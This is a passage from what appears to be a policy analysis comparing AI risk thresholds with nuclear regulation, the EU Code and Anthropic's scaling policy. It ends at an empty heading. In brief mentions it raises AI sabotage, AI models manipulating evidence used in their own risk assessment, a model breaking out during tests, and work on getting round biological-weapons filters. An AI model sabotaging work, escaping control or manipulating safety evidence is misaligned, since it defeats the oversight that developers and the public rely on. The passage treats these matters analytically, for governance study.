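Appendix 3.3 of the EU Code applies this principle to safeguards. A company must test its safeguards with a breadth and depth that reflect how much its finding of acceptable risk depends on them. For example, the filter in the ransomware table lowers the first probability from 0.8 to 0.6, which reduces the highest estimate of added losses from 103 a year to 74. If the limit is 100, the company can be sure of staying within it only because of the filter, so it would have to attack the filter thoroughly and consider how likely the filter is to become less effective later. If the limit is 1,000, lighter tests would be enough because the filter could fail completely without changing the decision.

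This rule differs from the Code's general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, because the size of a risk doesn't determine how much its acceptability depends on any one filter. But the rule applies only to safeguards, so it requires no extra scrutiny of other inputs, such as the phishing rate, however much the decision depends on them.

Jackson and colleagues extend the principle to whole risk models. Enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and an upper-bound estimate, whereas a lower bound or a sense of direction may be enough for deciding which safeguards to work on first. Two risk models could give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, so a model that is inadequate for enforcing a threshold can still be good enough for choosing a safeguard. They also suggest that the two uses may need differently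 built risk models, one that is clear around the threshold and one that accurately represents how each safeguard interrupts the path to harm. If so, extra work on a model built for ranking won't necessarily make it fit for enforcing a threshold.

How much a decision rests on an estimate also depends on where in the process the company uses it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes direct from indirect use of risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In direct use, a company estimates the risk before a decision and compares the estimate with the threshold. In indirect use, it models risk in advance to work out which capabilities would make the risk too high and which safeguards would bring it back down. It sets its capability thresholds based on that modeling, and later decisions depend mainly on tests of what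 the model can do.

Koessler and colleagues considered AI risk estimates highly unreliable, so they recommended that companies rely primarily on capability thresholds. They thought risk thresholds could inform both kinds of use but should not determine either, and could be used more directly if the estimates improved. This applies the nuclear principle in reverse, because the company takes the quality of its estimates as given and limits how much its decisions depend on them.

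Estimates used indirectly may still need as much rigor, though. Suppose a company assumes in its risk model that criminals need an AI model that can write complete malware, when partial help would be enough. The company then sets its capability threshold too high, and the same error affects its decision on every AI model that falls below the threshold. An estimate that affects ten later decisions arguably deserves more care than an estimate that affects one.

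### A procedure for AI decisions

No regulator or developer has adopted a general rule of this kind for AI. An illustrative version could have five steps.

1. Name the decision, including who will get access, with which tools and for how long.
2. State what the estimate must show, such as "fewer than 100 added losses a year" or "filter A prevents more losses than filter B".
3. Bound the risk, using assumptions that a skeptical outsider would accept as pessimistic.
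4. Compare the bound with the limit. If it is far below, write down the reasoning and go ahead.
5. If it is close to the limit or above it, deepen the analysis and compare again. If the answer is still unclear, narrow the decision or don't proceed.

The order of the first two steps matters because a company that sees the estimate first can choose a limit to suit it. Koessler and colleagues make a similar argument for setting risk thresholds in advance, but warn that a threshold also gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Someone outside the team that wants to go ahead should therefore check the pessimistic assumptions in step 3.

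When a decision calls for deeper analysis, it is usually better to vary each input and see which ones could change the decision than to add detail everywhere. If a wide range of values for one input barely affects the result, the company can leave that input rough and spend its time elsewhere. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. Extra complexity can also make a result look more accurate than it is, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that current data justify much of it.

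Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could trigger a set of in-depth evaluations, possibly with outside evaluators, so a result above the limit needn't mean an immediate refusal.

### One AI model and three decisions

The company in the ransomware example could need three quite different analyses of the same AI model. The figures below are invented, and the limit is 100 added losses a year.

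Suppose the company wants 30 of its engineers to start using the model. The criminal group would need stolen access or an employee's help. The company assumes a one-in-ten chance of that in a year, far above anything its security records suggest. It also assumes that the model always produces working malware and that someone at the target firm always runs it. With 2,000 attempts and the last two probabilities unchanged, a group with access would cause 240 losses, 228 more than the baseline. With a one-in-ten chance of access, the average increase is about 23 losses, and it stays within the limit unless that chance is above 44%.

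An analyst could do this in an afternoon, though the number of attempts and the last two probabilities still need some support. The calculation covers only ransomware, so the company would need a separate analysis of what the model might do autonomously. It also concerns an average, so a company that wanted to rule out a single very bad year would have to set a different limit.

The company also has to choose which of two filters to build first. One reduces the chance of obtaining working malware from 0.8 to 0.6, and the other makes phishing messages a tenth less effective. The true phishing probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, but it doesn't affect the choice. At the low end, the malware filter cuts yearly losses from 19 to 14, and the phishing filter cuts them to 17. At the high end, the malware filter cuts them from 115 to 86, and the phishing filter cuts them to 104. The malware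 filter is better across this range because it removes a quarter of the losses whatever the phishing probability, while the phishing filter removes a tenth. The company therefore needs decent evidence about how well the two filters work, but it doesn't need a more precise estimate of the phishing probability to make this choice.

Opening a public API without either filter is much harder to justify. The pessimistic assumptions give 228 added losses, since anyone can open an account, and even the more realistic range of 7 to 103 crosses the limit. If the company runs a phishing trial with this AI model and narrows the probability to between 0.2 and 0.4, added losses are between 26 and 65. But if the group makes 3,000 attempts a year, the top of the range is back at 103. The company also needs good evidence about the number of attempts, or it has to open the API in stages and watch for a rise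 in attacks.

The ladder in the previous section would have required an outside assessor and high and low values for every step before the engineers could start. It would have set no requirements for the choice of filter, because that isn't a stage in a model's lifecycle.

### Whether the rule is circular

This procedure seems to need an estimate of the risk to decide how good the estimate must be. Fixed tiers are meant to avoid this circularity.

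The usual reply is that the first estimate only has to be an upper bound on the risk. If that bound is below the limit, the true risk is too, and nobody needs to know its exact size. If the bound is too pessimistic, the company does some unnecessary work. An analyst using this approach to screen the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face breach would have started by assuming that the model could break out, so the company's low opinion of the model's abilities wouldn't have mattered.

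The European Commission's EU Code contains two screens of this general kind, though neither is quite a bounding analysis. The first allows methods below the state of the art if they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. The second lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but only if the company foresees no materially different scenarios, the new model scores essentially no higher on light benchmarks, and no known difference between the models may materially raise the risk. The company then doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later stops qualifying as one, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

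That comparison is only as good as the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore show that a new model is no riskier than an old one without anyone having established how risky the old one is.

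Pessimistic screening avoids the circularity only if it produces a true upper bound, which is hard to guarantee for AI. A probability can't exceed 1, but the number of attacks and the damage from each have no such limit. The analyst may also leave out a whole type of attack, and pessimistic values for the listed scenarios won't make up for the omission. The NRC accepts that, even for reactors, the size of an unanalyzed contribution to risk is difficult, if not impossible, to determine. AI risk models probably leave out more, and Jackson and colleagues report a concern that many of them give only lower bounds.

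For the gravest harms, a sound upper bound on the risk may also be too high to be useful. If an analyst assumes that an AI model gives terrorists all the help they need to make a biological weapon, the resulting estimate will exceed any limit a company could defend. The procedure would then require a full analysis every time. That may well be right, but the procedure would then save work over a fixed ladder mostly on decisions with less at stake.

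Companies could also understate how much they rely on an estimate. When a nuclear plant relies less on its PRA, it relies more on engineering codes and safety margins that the NRC checks separately. An AI company that claims to rely mainly on expert judgment may have no comparable safeguards. One check would be to ask whether the company would still go ahead if the estimate were ten times higher. If not, the decision rests on the estimate, whatever the company says about its other reasons. In the ransomware example, 46 added losses would become 460, which is acceptable under a limit of 1,000 but not under one of 100.

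## The view that decisions should turn on the change in risk, as in nuclear regulation

The limits in the ransomware example all apply to added losses, so the company never has to decide whether the 12 losses that would happen anyway are acceptable. On this view, a developer should judge every decision the same way, by estimating how much it would add to the risk and comparing that increase with a limit. The developer should examine the total risk only if the increase is large enough to matter.

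The precedent is Regulatory Guide 1.174, in which the NRC gives numerical guidelines and the rules for matching the analysis to the decision. The guidelines are for judging proposed changes to a plant that already has a license, not for deciding whether the plant should be running.

### The acceptance guidelines

The NRC measures risk by core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF). CDF is the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. A CDF of 10⁻⁴ means one such accident, on average, per 10,000 years of reactor operation. LERF is the expected number, per reactor per year, of large radioactive releases that happen before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

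| Effect of the change | CDF, per reactor per year | LERF, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decrease | Any clear decrease | Any clear decrease | The change satisfies the guideline, and the plant need not calculate the total |
| Very small increase | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | The NRC considers it without a calculation of the total |
| Small increase | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | The NRC considers it only if the plant can reasonably show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
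| Larger increase | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | The NRC would not normally consider it |

A request has to pass on both measures, and the LERF figures are ten times lower throughout. "Considers" means that a request with a result in one of the middle rows gets a review, but not automatic approval.

A plant's operator can propose a very small increase without calculating the plant's total CDF. But if there are signs that the total is considerably above 10⁻⁴, the NRC wants the operator to look for ways to lower it, and the operator may have to justify not doing so. The signs could be a partial analysis whose result already exceeds that figure, a weakness found by another kind of study, or the plant's own operating history.

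According to NRC (1997), the staff's main worry about the draft guidelines was that everyone would spend significant resources on changes in core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) that were too small to estimate meaningfully. A rule based on the change in risk has this weakness when the change is small, because the change can be smaller than the error in the model used to estimate it.

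### Three requests from one reactor

Suppose a reactor has a baseline CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, or one core damage accident in 25,000 years, and its operator is thinking about three separate changes.

| Increase in CDF | Share of the baseline | New total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25% | 4.05 × 10⁻⁵ | Very small: the NRC considers it, and the operator need not have calculated the baseline |
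| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Small: the NRC considers it if the operator can show that the total is below 10⁻⁴, as it is here |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Too large: the NRC would not normally consider it |

The last request fails even though the new total would still be well below 10⁻⁴. A reactor that started at 6 × 10⁻⁵ could keep running, but this one normally can't move to that level in a single step. The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have let plants drop any measure not needed for adequate protection of the public. It chose to allow only small increases because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up, even in a mature industry.

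The middle result depends on the plant's baseline CDF. At a plant with a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the NRC wouldn't consider an increase of 3 × 10⁻⁶, because the operator couldn't show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴.

The LERF column can also change the outcome. If 40% of the accidents added by the first request led to a large early release, LERF would rise by 2 × 10⁻⁷, which falls in the "small" row. The operator would then have to show that total LERF is below 10⁻⁵ after all.

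### Where the numbers come from

The guidelines derive from the safety goals that the NRC's commissioners adopted in 1986. The goals define acceptable risk from a nuclear plant as 0.1 percent of the other risks that the public faces. This standard applies separately to deaths soon after an accident and to deaths from cancer years later.

Nobody can compare a pump repair directly with the public's risk of cancer, so the NRC uses surrogate measures, which are the frequencies of intermediate events and are easier to estimate than the final harm. CDF stands in for the risk of later cancer deaths, and LERF for the risk of early deaths. To illustrate with round numbers, if other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the goal of 0.1 percent of that risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. If a large early release would give somebody living near the plant a 3 percent chance of early death, a LERF of 10⁻⁵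 per year means a yearly risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷ to that person, which is within the goal.

An operator may skip the surrogates and compare its plant with the health objectives directly. It would then have to model how radiation spreads and whom it harms, and the NRC would pay extra attention to the assumptions and uncertainties in that part of the analysis. The guidelines are convenient mostly because they stop at an earlier event, whose frequency engineers know how to estimate.

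However, the surrogates and the numbers in the guide are for light-water reactors, the standard type in the US. "Core damage" is hard to apply to a reactor whose fuel is normally molten. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the NRC's work on a broader measure that could cover advanced reactors of any design.

The thresholds for very small increases are one percent of the corresponding totals. The CDF threshold of 10⁻⁶ is one percent of 10⁻⁴, and the 1997 staff paper described the LERF threshold as one percent of the 10⁻⁵ guideline value.

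The NRC uses mean values because of the way it developed the guidelines, and a mean can be much higher than the most likely value. Suppose an operator is 90 percent sure a change would add 5 × 10⁻⁷ to CDF, but sees a 10 percent chance that some equipment is less reliable than it looks and the true increase is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The most likely increase is "very small", but the mean is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the request belongs one row down and the operator has to show its total CDF. Using the mean counts the operator's uncertainty against the request without making the operator plan for the worst case every time.

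### Blurred lines and four other principles

The NRC deliberately made the boundaries between the rows approximate. It calls the numbers indicative and can decide either way when a result is close to a boundary. An operator whose result is slightly over can still argue that the calculation leaves out a benefit or includes some very pessimistic assumptions. The operator then has to explain, among other things, what is driving the result, whether it could make the change with a smaller increase in risk, what benefits the change would bring, and how earlier changes have affected the trend in risk.

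Keeping the increase small is also only one of five principles that a change is expected to meet:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth, the practice of having several successive protections in case one fails.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
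5. The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

Defense in depth matters most for the argument about AI because it covers what the risk model leaves out. The NRC values it partly as protection against failures nobody has foreseen, which can't appear in any calculation. For reactors it has four layers: a robust design that prevents trouble from starting, systems that stop trouble from damaging the core, a containment that holds in radioactive material, and shelter or evacuation for people nearby. A change should leave a reasonable balance among them and should not rely too heavily on procedures in place of equipment.

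So the NRC could reject a change even when the calculated increase in risk is very small. For example, an operator might want to replace an installed backup pump with a portable one that staff would wheel in during an emergency. Its analysts calculate an increase of 5 × 10⁻⁷, assuming that staff nearly always connect the pump in time. The NRC could still reasonably object that the plant would be relying on a procedure instead of installed equipment.

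The plant must likewise maintain its safety margins, either by continuing to meet the engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis or by proposing new ones that leave enough room for error. Under the monitoring principle, the operator must track the equipment its analysis depends on and catch any decline well before it affects public safety.

The guidelines' blurred boundaries become strict when operators approve their own changes. Some programs let a plant make certain kinds of changes without sending each one to the NRC, but the operator can't treat the guidelines as met if its result exceeds them, even slightly. It can still send the change to the NRC with more information, and the agency can then use its discretion. This difference makes sense because an operator that wants a change is badly placed to decide that a small excess doesn't matter. AI developers approve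 nearly all of their own decisions, so if they adopted the guidelines, they would have to treat them as strict limits too.

### Ten small changes

Suppose the operator of the same reactor, with its baseline CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, makes ten changes over several years that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC would consider each change without a calculation of total CDF because each increase is below 10⁻⁶. Together they add 9 × 10⁻⁶ and bring CDF to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. If the operator had requested all ten at once, it would have had to show that total CDF was below 10⁻⁴. Twelve such changes would add 1.08 × 10⁻⁵, and the NRC would not normally consider a single request for an increase of that size.

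The NRC deals with this mainly through record-keeping. The operator's PRA should already include the effects of earlier changes. If the NRC has reviewed a change that the operator hasn't yet added to its PRA, the operator's next request must list the change's calculated effect on CDF and LERF, any arguments or added precautions that helped justify it, and the results of monitoring. The list can also include changes that lowered the risk. The agency wants to see that the operator isn't just using risk analysis to keep raising the risk.

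An operator may also bundle changes into one request, and the NRC then compares their combined effect on risk with the guidelines. But the operator can't offset a higher risk from fairly common events, such as a leaking steam generator tube, with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

None of this puts a fixed cap on the total increase, because once the PRA includes the earlier changes, the next increase starts from a higher baseline. Arithmetically, this reactor could make 66 changes of 9 × 10⁻⁷ before its total reached 10⁻⁴. In practice, the NRC would see the trend long before then and could refuse further changes. That protection depends on one agency receiving the requests and one operator being responsible for the plant's total.

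### Which changes need approval

Regulatory Guide 1.174 helps the NRC decide whether to approve a proposed change. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes need that approval. An operator compares a proposed change with a list of criteria and needs a license amendment if the change meets any of them. The criteria include "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, and a departure from the method of analysis in the operator's safety report.

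50.59 sorts changes into those that need approval and those that don't. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, writes in *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024) that 50.59 "is not a determination of safety nor of overall acceptability". A safe change may still need approval, and one that doesn't need it must still comply with every other rule.

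When the NRC wrote the current version of 50.59 in 1999, it required operators to use engineering judgment and qualitative assessment, rather than PRA results, to show that an increase was minimal. That is now changing in two ways.

In June 2026 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which accepts the institute's method as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria, according to PRIA's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks federal rules. The guide applies to certain non-light-water reactors. The draft version, NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025), explains that the case for licensing these plants relies more than usual on a PRA, so the older criteria may not fit them well. The operator first checks whether the method applies to what it wants to do. It then screens the change for adverse effects on the plant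 or procedures described in its safety report, and tests whatever remains against nine criteria to see whether it must ask the NRC for approval. Using the guide is voluntary, but an operator that chooses to use it needs a license condition and at least a partial exemption from 50.59.

The other revision is still a proposal. In July 2026 the agency proposed a package that it called the most comprehensive modernization of reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). One part of it, in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let any operator use changes in CDF and LERF to show that an increase is no more than minimal. The operator's PRA would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must already have accepted that PRA in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve defense in depth and safety margins, and the remaining 50.59 criteria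 would still apply. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reported that comments were due by August 31.

The proposal relies on the 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174 for the meaning of core damage frequency, large early release frequency and defense in depth. Its sections on plant changes offer no new acceptance guidelines, but the proposal brings those measures into decisions that operators make on their own. The NRC reasons that a very small, quantifiable increase in risk is unlikely to undermine a safety case that engineers established by other means. It can trust the operators' numbers here partly because it has already examined the models that produce them, whereas no AI developer has a risk model with that kind of approval.

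### Why a difference can be easier to estimate

The best argument for applying this approach to AI is that many of the unknowns are the same before and after a decision. The NRC expects operators to address fewer model uncertainties when they estimate only a change in risk, because most of the plant stays the same.

Suppose the company in the ransomware example already sells access to its AI model and wants to release an update. Tests suggest the update would raise the group's chance of obtaining working malware from 0.80 to 0.82, with everything else the same. If the chance that an employee runs the malware is 0.3, yearly losses rise from about 57.6 to 59, an increase of 1.4. Because the evidence about phishing is poor, the total could be anywhere from 19 to 115 losses, but the increase would be between 0.5 and 2.9.

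The two ranges are equally wide in relative terms, since the top of each is six times the bottom. The company hasn't learned anything about phishing. But if its limit is 10 added losses per update, it can tell whether this update meets the limit without learning more. It also doesn't have to estimate the losses from all the criminals who never use its model, which would be far harder than estimating anything in the table.

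This approach does need a good measurement of the difference between the two versions. If the tests can only place the new figure between 0.77 and 0.87, the update might make things slightly better or add just over 10 losses. Running the same tests on both versions helps, because testers who are less skilled than real criminals will get scores that are too low from both, and some of that error cancels out in the comparison. It won't cancel if the new version is much more useful to skilled people in particular.

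In 1997, NRC staff concluded that under 50.59 an operator couldn't compare a result from an old method with a result from a new one, and would have to analyze the plant before and after the change with the same method. AI developers often replace their tests because models keep reaching the top scores on the old ones. A developer that wants to show a small change in risk will have to run the new test on the old model as well.

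The other argument is that fully evaluating every update takes too much work. If a company updates its model every month, and each full evaluation takes the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests, it would spend 240 business days a year on evaluations, close to the whole working year, even though most of the updates will be minor. The company will either stop updating, which can leave known problems in place, or do full assessments badly. It would be better to do one full assessment carefully and then track what changes.

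A sorting rule like 50.59 could help with that. As an illustration (no regulator or developer has adopted such a rule), the company could release an update on its own authority if all of the following held:

- the update opens up no new kind of attack or accident;
- side-by-side tests show no more than a minimal increase at any step of the existing scenarios;
- the filters and monitoring are at least as strong as before;
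- the tests are the ones it used for the last full assessment.

A fix to the model's arithmetic would probably pass a test for minimal added risk, but giving the model a web browser would not, because the model could then do things that the earlier assessment didn't cover. Someone outside the company would still need to define "minimal" and add up the risk from successive updates.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

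The EU Code already contains a comparative test, the "similarly safe or safer" screen described earlier, which can exempt a company from using independent evaluators if a new model is no riskier than a reference model.

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and then makes a smaller, cheaper one from it. The small model scores lower on every relevant benchmark, has the same filters and uses the same tools. The company would have little reason to repeat the full assessment. But if it then connects the small model to customers' email accounts, it can no longer rely on the large model's assessment, however low the small model's scores, because the large model had no such access.

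The NRC lets an operator add a small amount of risk if it can show that the plant's total risk is acceptable, whereas the Code's test allows essentially no increase. The test is therefore useful for smaller versions and minor revisions of a model, but not for a developer's next flagship, which is supposed to be more capable.

The Code is more lenient than the NRC about the starting point. The NRC wants evidence about total risk once an increase is more than very small. Under the Code, the reference model can be an older one that has never had a full assessment.

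Using a named reference gives some protection against the problem of ten small changes. If the company compares every new version with the same reference model, small increases can't build up unnoticed, because the tenth version has to match the original and not just the ninth. This protection is lost if the company can keep choosing a newer reference. A reactor's baseline also moves each time the operator updates its PRA, but the operator has to show the NRC the trend.

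### When a rival moves first

Some developers' policies apply the same reasoning to their competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival's release.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, because the added risk from Anthropic's own model would then be small.

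On this view, the rival has already raised the baseline risk. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, a filter on one company's model mostly sends them to the other company. In debates about open-weight models, this change is called marginal risk, meaning the harm that publishing the weights makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. The concept is useful because showing that an open model will answer a dangerous question proves little if a library book also contains the answer.

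But the marginal risk depends heavily on what the analyst counts as already available. Suppose the company in the ransomware example is considering publishing its weights. Without the filter, yearly losses would be about 58.

| What criminals already have | Losses before the release | Losses the release adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model | 12 | 46 |
| The company's own API, with its malware filter | 43 | 14 |
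| A rival's comparable open weights | 58 | 0 |

All three rows describe the same release, and each could be an honest estimate of the harm it adds. With a limit of 20 added losses, the company would have to keep the weights private under the first row but could publish them under the other two. It could move from the first row to the second by opening an API and waiting a few months.

A reactor operator has less room to do this because its baseline is the risk from its own plant, which it can't raise by pointing to a worse plant. The 10⁻⁴ figure also applies to the plant's total risk, regardless of how that risk accumulated. The rival-release clauses have no comparable limit on total risk. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer slows a race toward weaker safeguards but doesn't stop it, since a company with strong safeguards could give up most of them and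 still be slightly more protective than a rival with none.

A limit on each developer's added risk mainly restricts whichever developer is in front. If three developers publish equally capable weights one after another, the first adds 46 losses a year and the other two add none. Under a limit of 20, the first would have to hold back its weights, while the others could publish theirs as soon as anyone broke the rule. The limit therefore needs someone with the authority to stop the developer in front.

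## The view that safeguards and argued judgment should decide instead of numerical limits

No regulator enforces a limit of that kind on AI developers, and real estimates would be far less reliable than the ransomware figures. Two groups conclude that AI decisions shouldn't depend on numerical limits at all. One wants developers to publish their reasoning and use judgment instead. The other wants requirements that apply regardless of the estimate, because it thinks developers already have too much discretion and that an official-looking estimate would help them justify whatever they had planned to do.

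### Anthropic's published arguments

Anthropic belongs to the first group, though its policy used to work more like a conditional ban. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 with Version 3.0.

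Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and appears to be the latest, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations use no numerical limits. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer should make a "strong argument" that the model won't cause a catastrophe or make one significantly more likely. The rigor required depends on what the model can do rather than on the stage it has reached. When sabotage by an AI model is merely plausible, a fairly simple argument based on the model's limited abilities may be enough. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, the analysis should meet very high standards of evidence and consider that the models may have manipulated that evidence. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the recommendations if its competitors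 don't.

The company does commit to publishing Risk Reports. For each type of catastrophe it tracks, it describes how its models might contribute, what the evidence shows about each model, and how well its safeguards work. It then assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

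The rules are stricter if Anthropic thinks AI is creating a high risk industry-wide and defends going ahead partly because its own models add little, which is the change-in-risk argument from the previous section. It must then compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve the report.

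A Risk Report is due every three to six months, not before each decision. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model already analyzed, so employees may be using the model well before outsiders read about its risks. The regular reports also cover such internal models, including at least those that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

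Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review. Reviewers assess the report's information, reasoning and redactions, and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

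### What replaced the pause

The current policy requires Anthropic to delay development or deployment in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their safeguards.

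Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, arguably the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but hasn't promised to.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

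Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to notice danger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. That incentive matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

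Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, were initially rather negative about the new policy. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and Anthropic probably won't face the same scrutiny if it admits to high risk in a report and defends going ahead. They also object that the company sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses its own redactions. But they came to prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do over a promise it might not keep, and they value the reports' coverage of internal models.

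Their preference seems reasonable for a voluntary policy. The case for it is weaker for regulation, because a regulator could apply the pause to every developer, which would remove most of the reason for dropping it.

### How well the arguments have held up

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, gave its conclusions in words. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The company concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society.

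METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

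This is a fairly good reason to publish the argument behind a rating. An outsider found specific errors in the reasoning, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published only the rating.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more serious problem that came to light in August. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, many of them hired by vendors with weak screening, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. When Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, the model flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises.

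The February report had listed these filters among the safeguards behind its "very low but not negligible" rating, which Anthropic has since downgraded. A numerical estimate could have rested on the same mistake. But an analyst who has to enter the share of traffic that passes through a filter may check the figure, while an author describing the filter in prose can more easily assume that it is always on.

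### Fixed requirements from critics of estimation

The second group includes researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If testers get working malware from a model in 80% of attempts, they know somebody can do at least that well. If they get none, a more skilled team might still succeed. They also argue that tests cannot reliably predict what the next model will do or how a model acting on its own will behave.

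Capability thresholds depend on such tests, so on MIRI's account a reassuring result can be misleading even if the developer follows its policy carefully. Turning the result into a probability makes this worse, because the number looks like a best estimate even if one of its inputs is only a minimum. The bounding analysis described earlier avoids this problem only if the analyst assumes the worst about the model's abilities instead of relying on tests it failed.

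*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers be required to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, a rule that doesn't depend on a risk estimate. These assumptions might include that the developers had considered every serious threat, that the test tasks resembled the real ones, and that the testers had drawn out the model's full abilities. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict regulator applying this rule would stop much frontier work.

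Approval regulation also puts the burden of proof on the company, which can't sell a product until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. The US uses this system for new drugs and aircraft. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a version for only the largest AI projects, with one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. The regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador says one of the main difficulties is specifying the criteria a model must meet to be ready for deployment.

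Salvador contrasts this with US rules for commercial rocket launches, which limit expected casualties among the public to 0.0001 per launch, or one per 10,000 launches. An analyst can estimate how often the rocket will fail, where the debris will land and how many people will be there. Suppose that one launch in 50 fails and that each failure causes 0.004 casualties on average. The expected number is then 0.00008 per launch, which is within the limit. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for a frontier AI model, or a comparable map of where its failures would cause harm.

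Approval regulation can use numbers, as the launch rule shows by being both a fixed requirement and a numerical limit. But estimates of the harm from AI differ so widely that, at least for now, approving an AI model would have to depend on something other than a numerical limit.

### Combining fixed requirements with estimates

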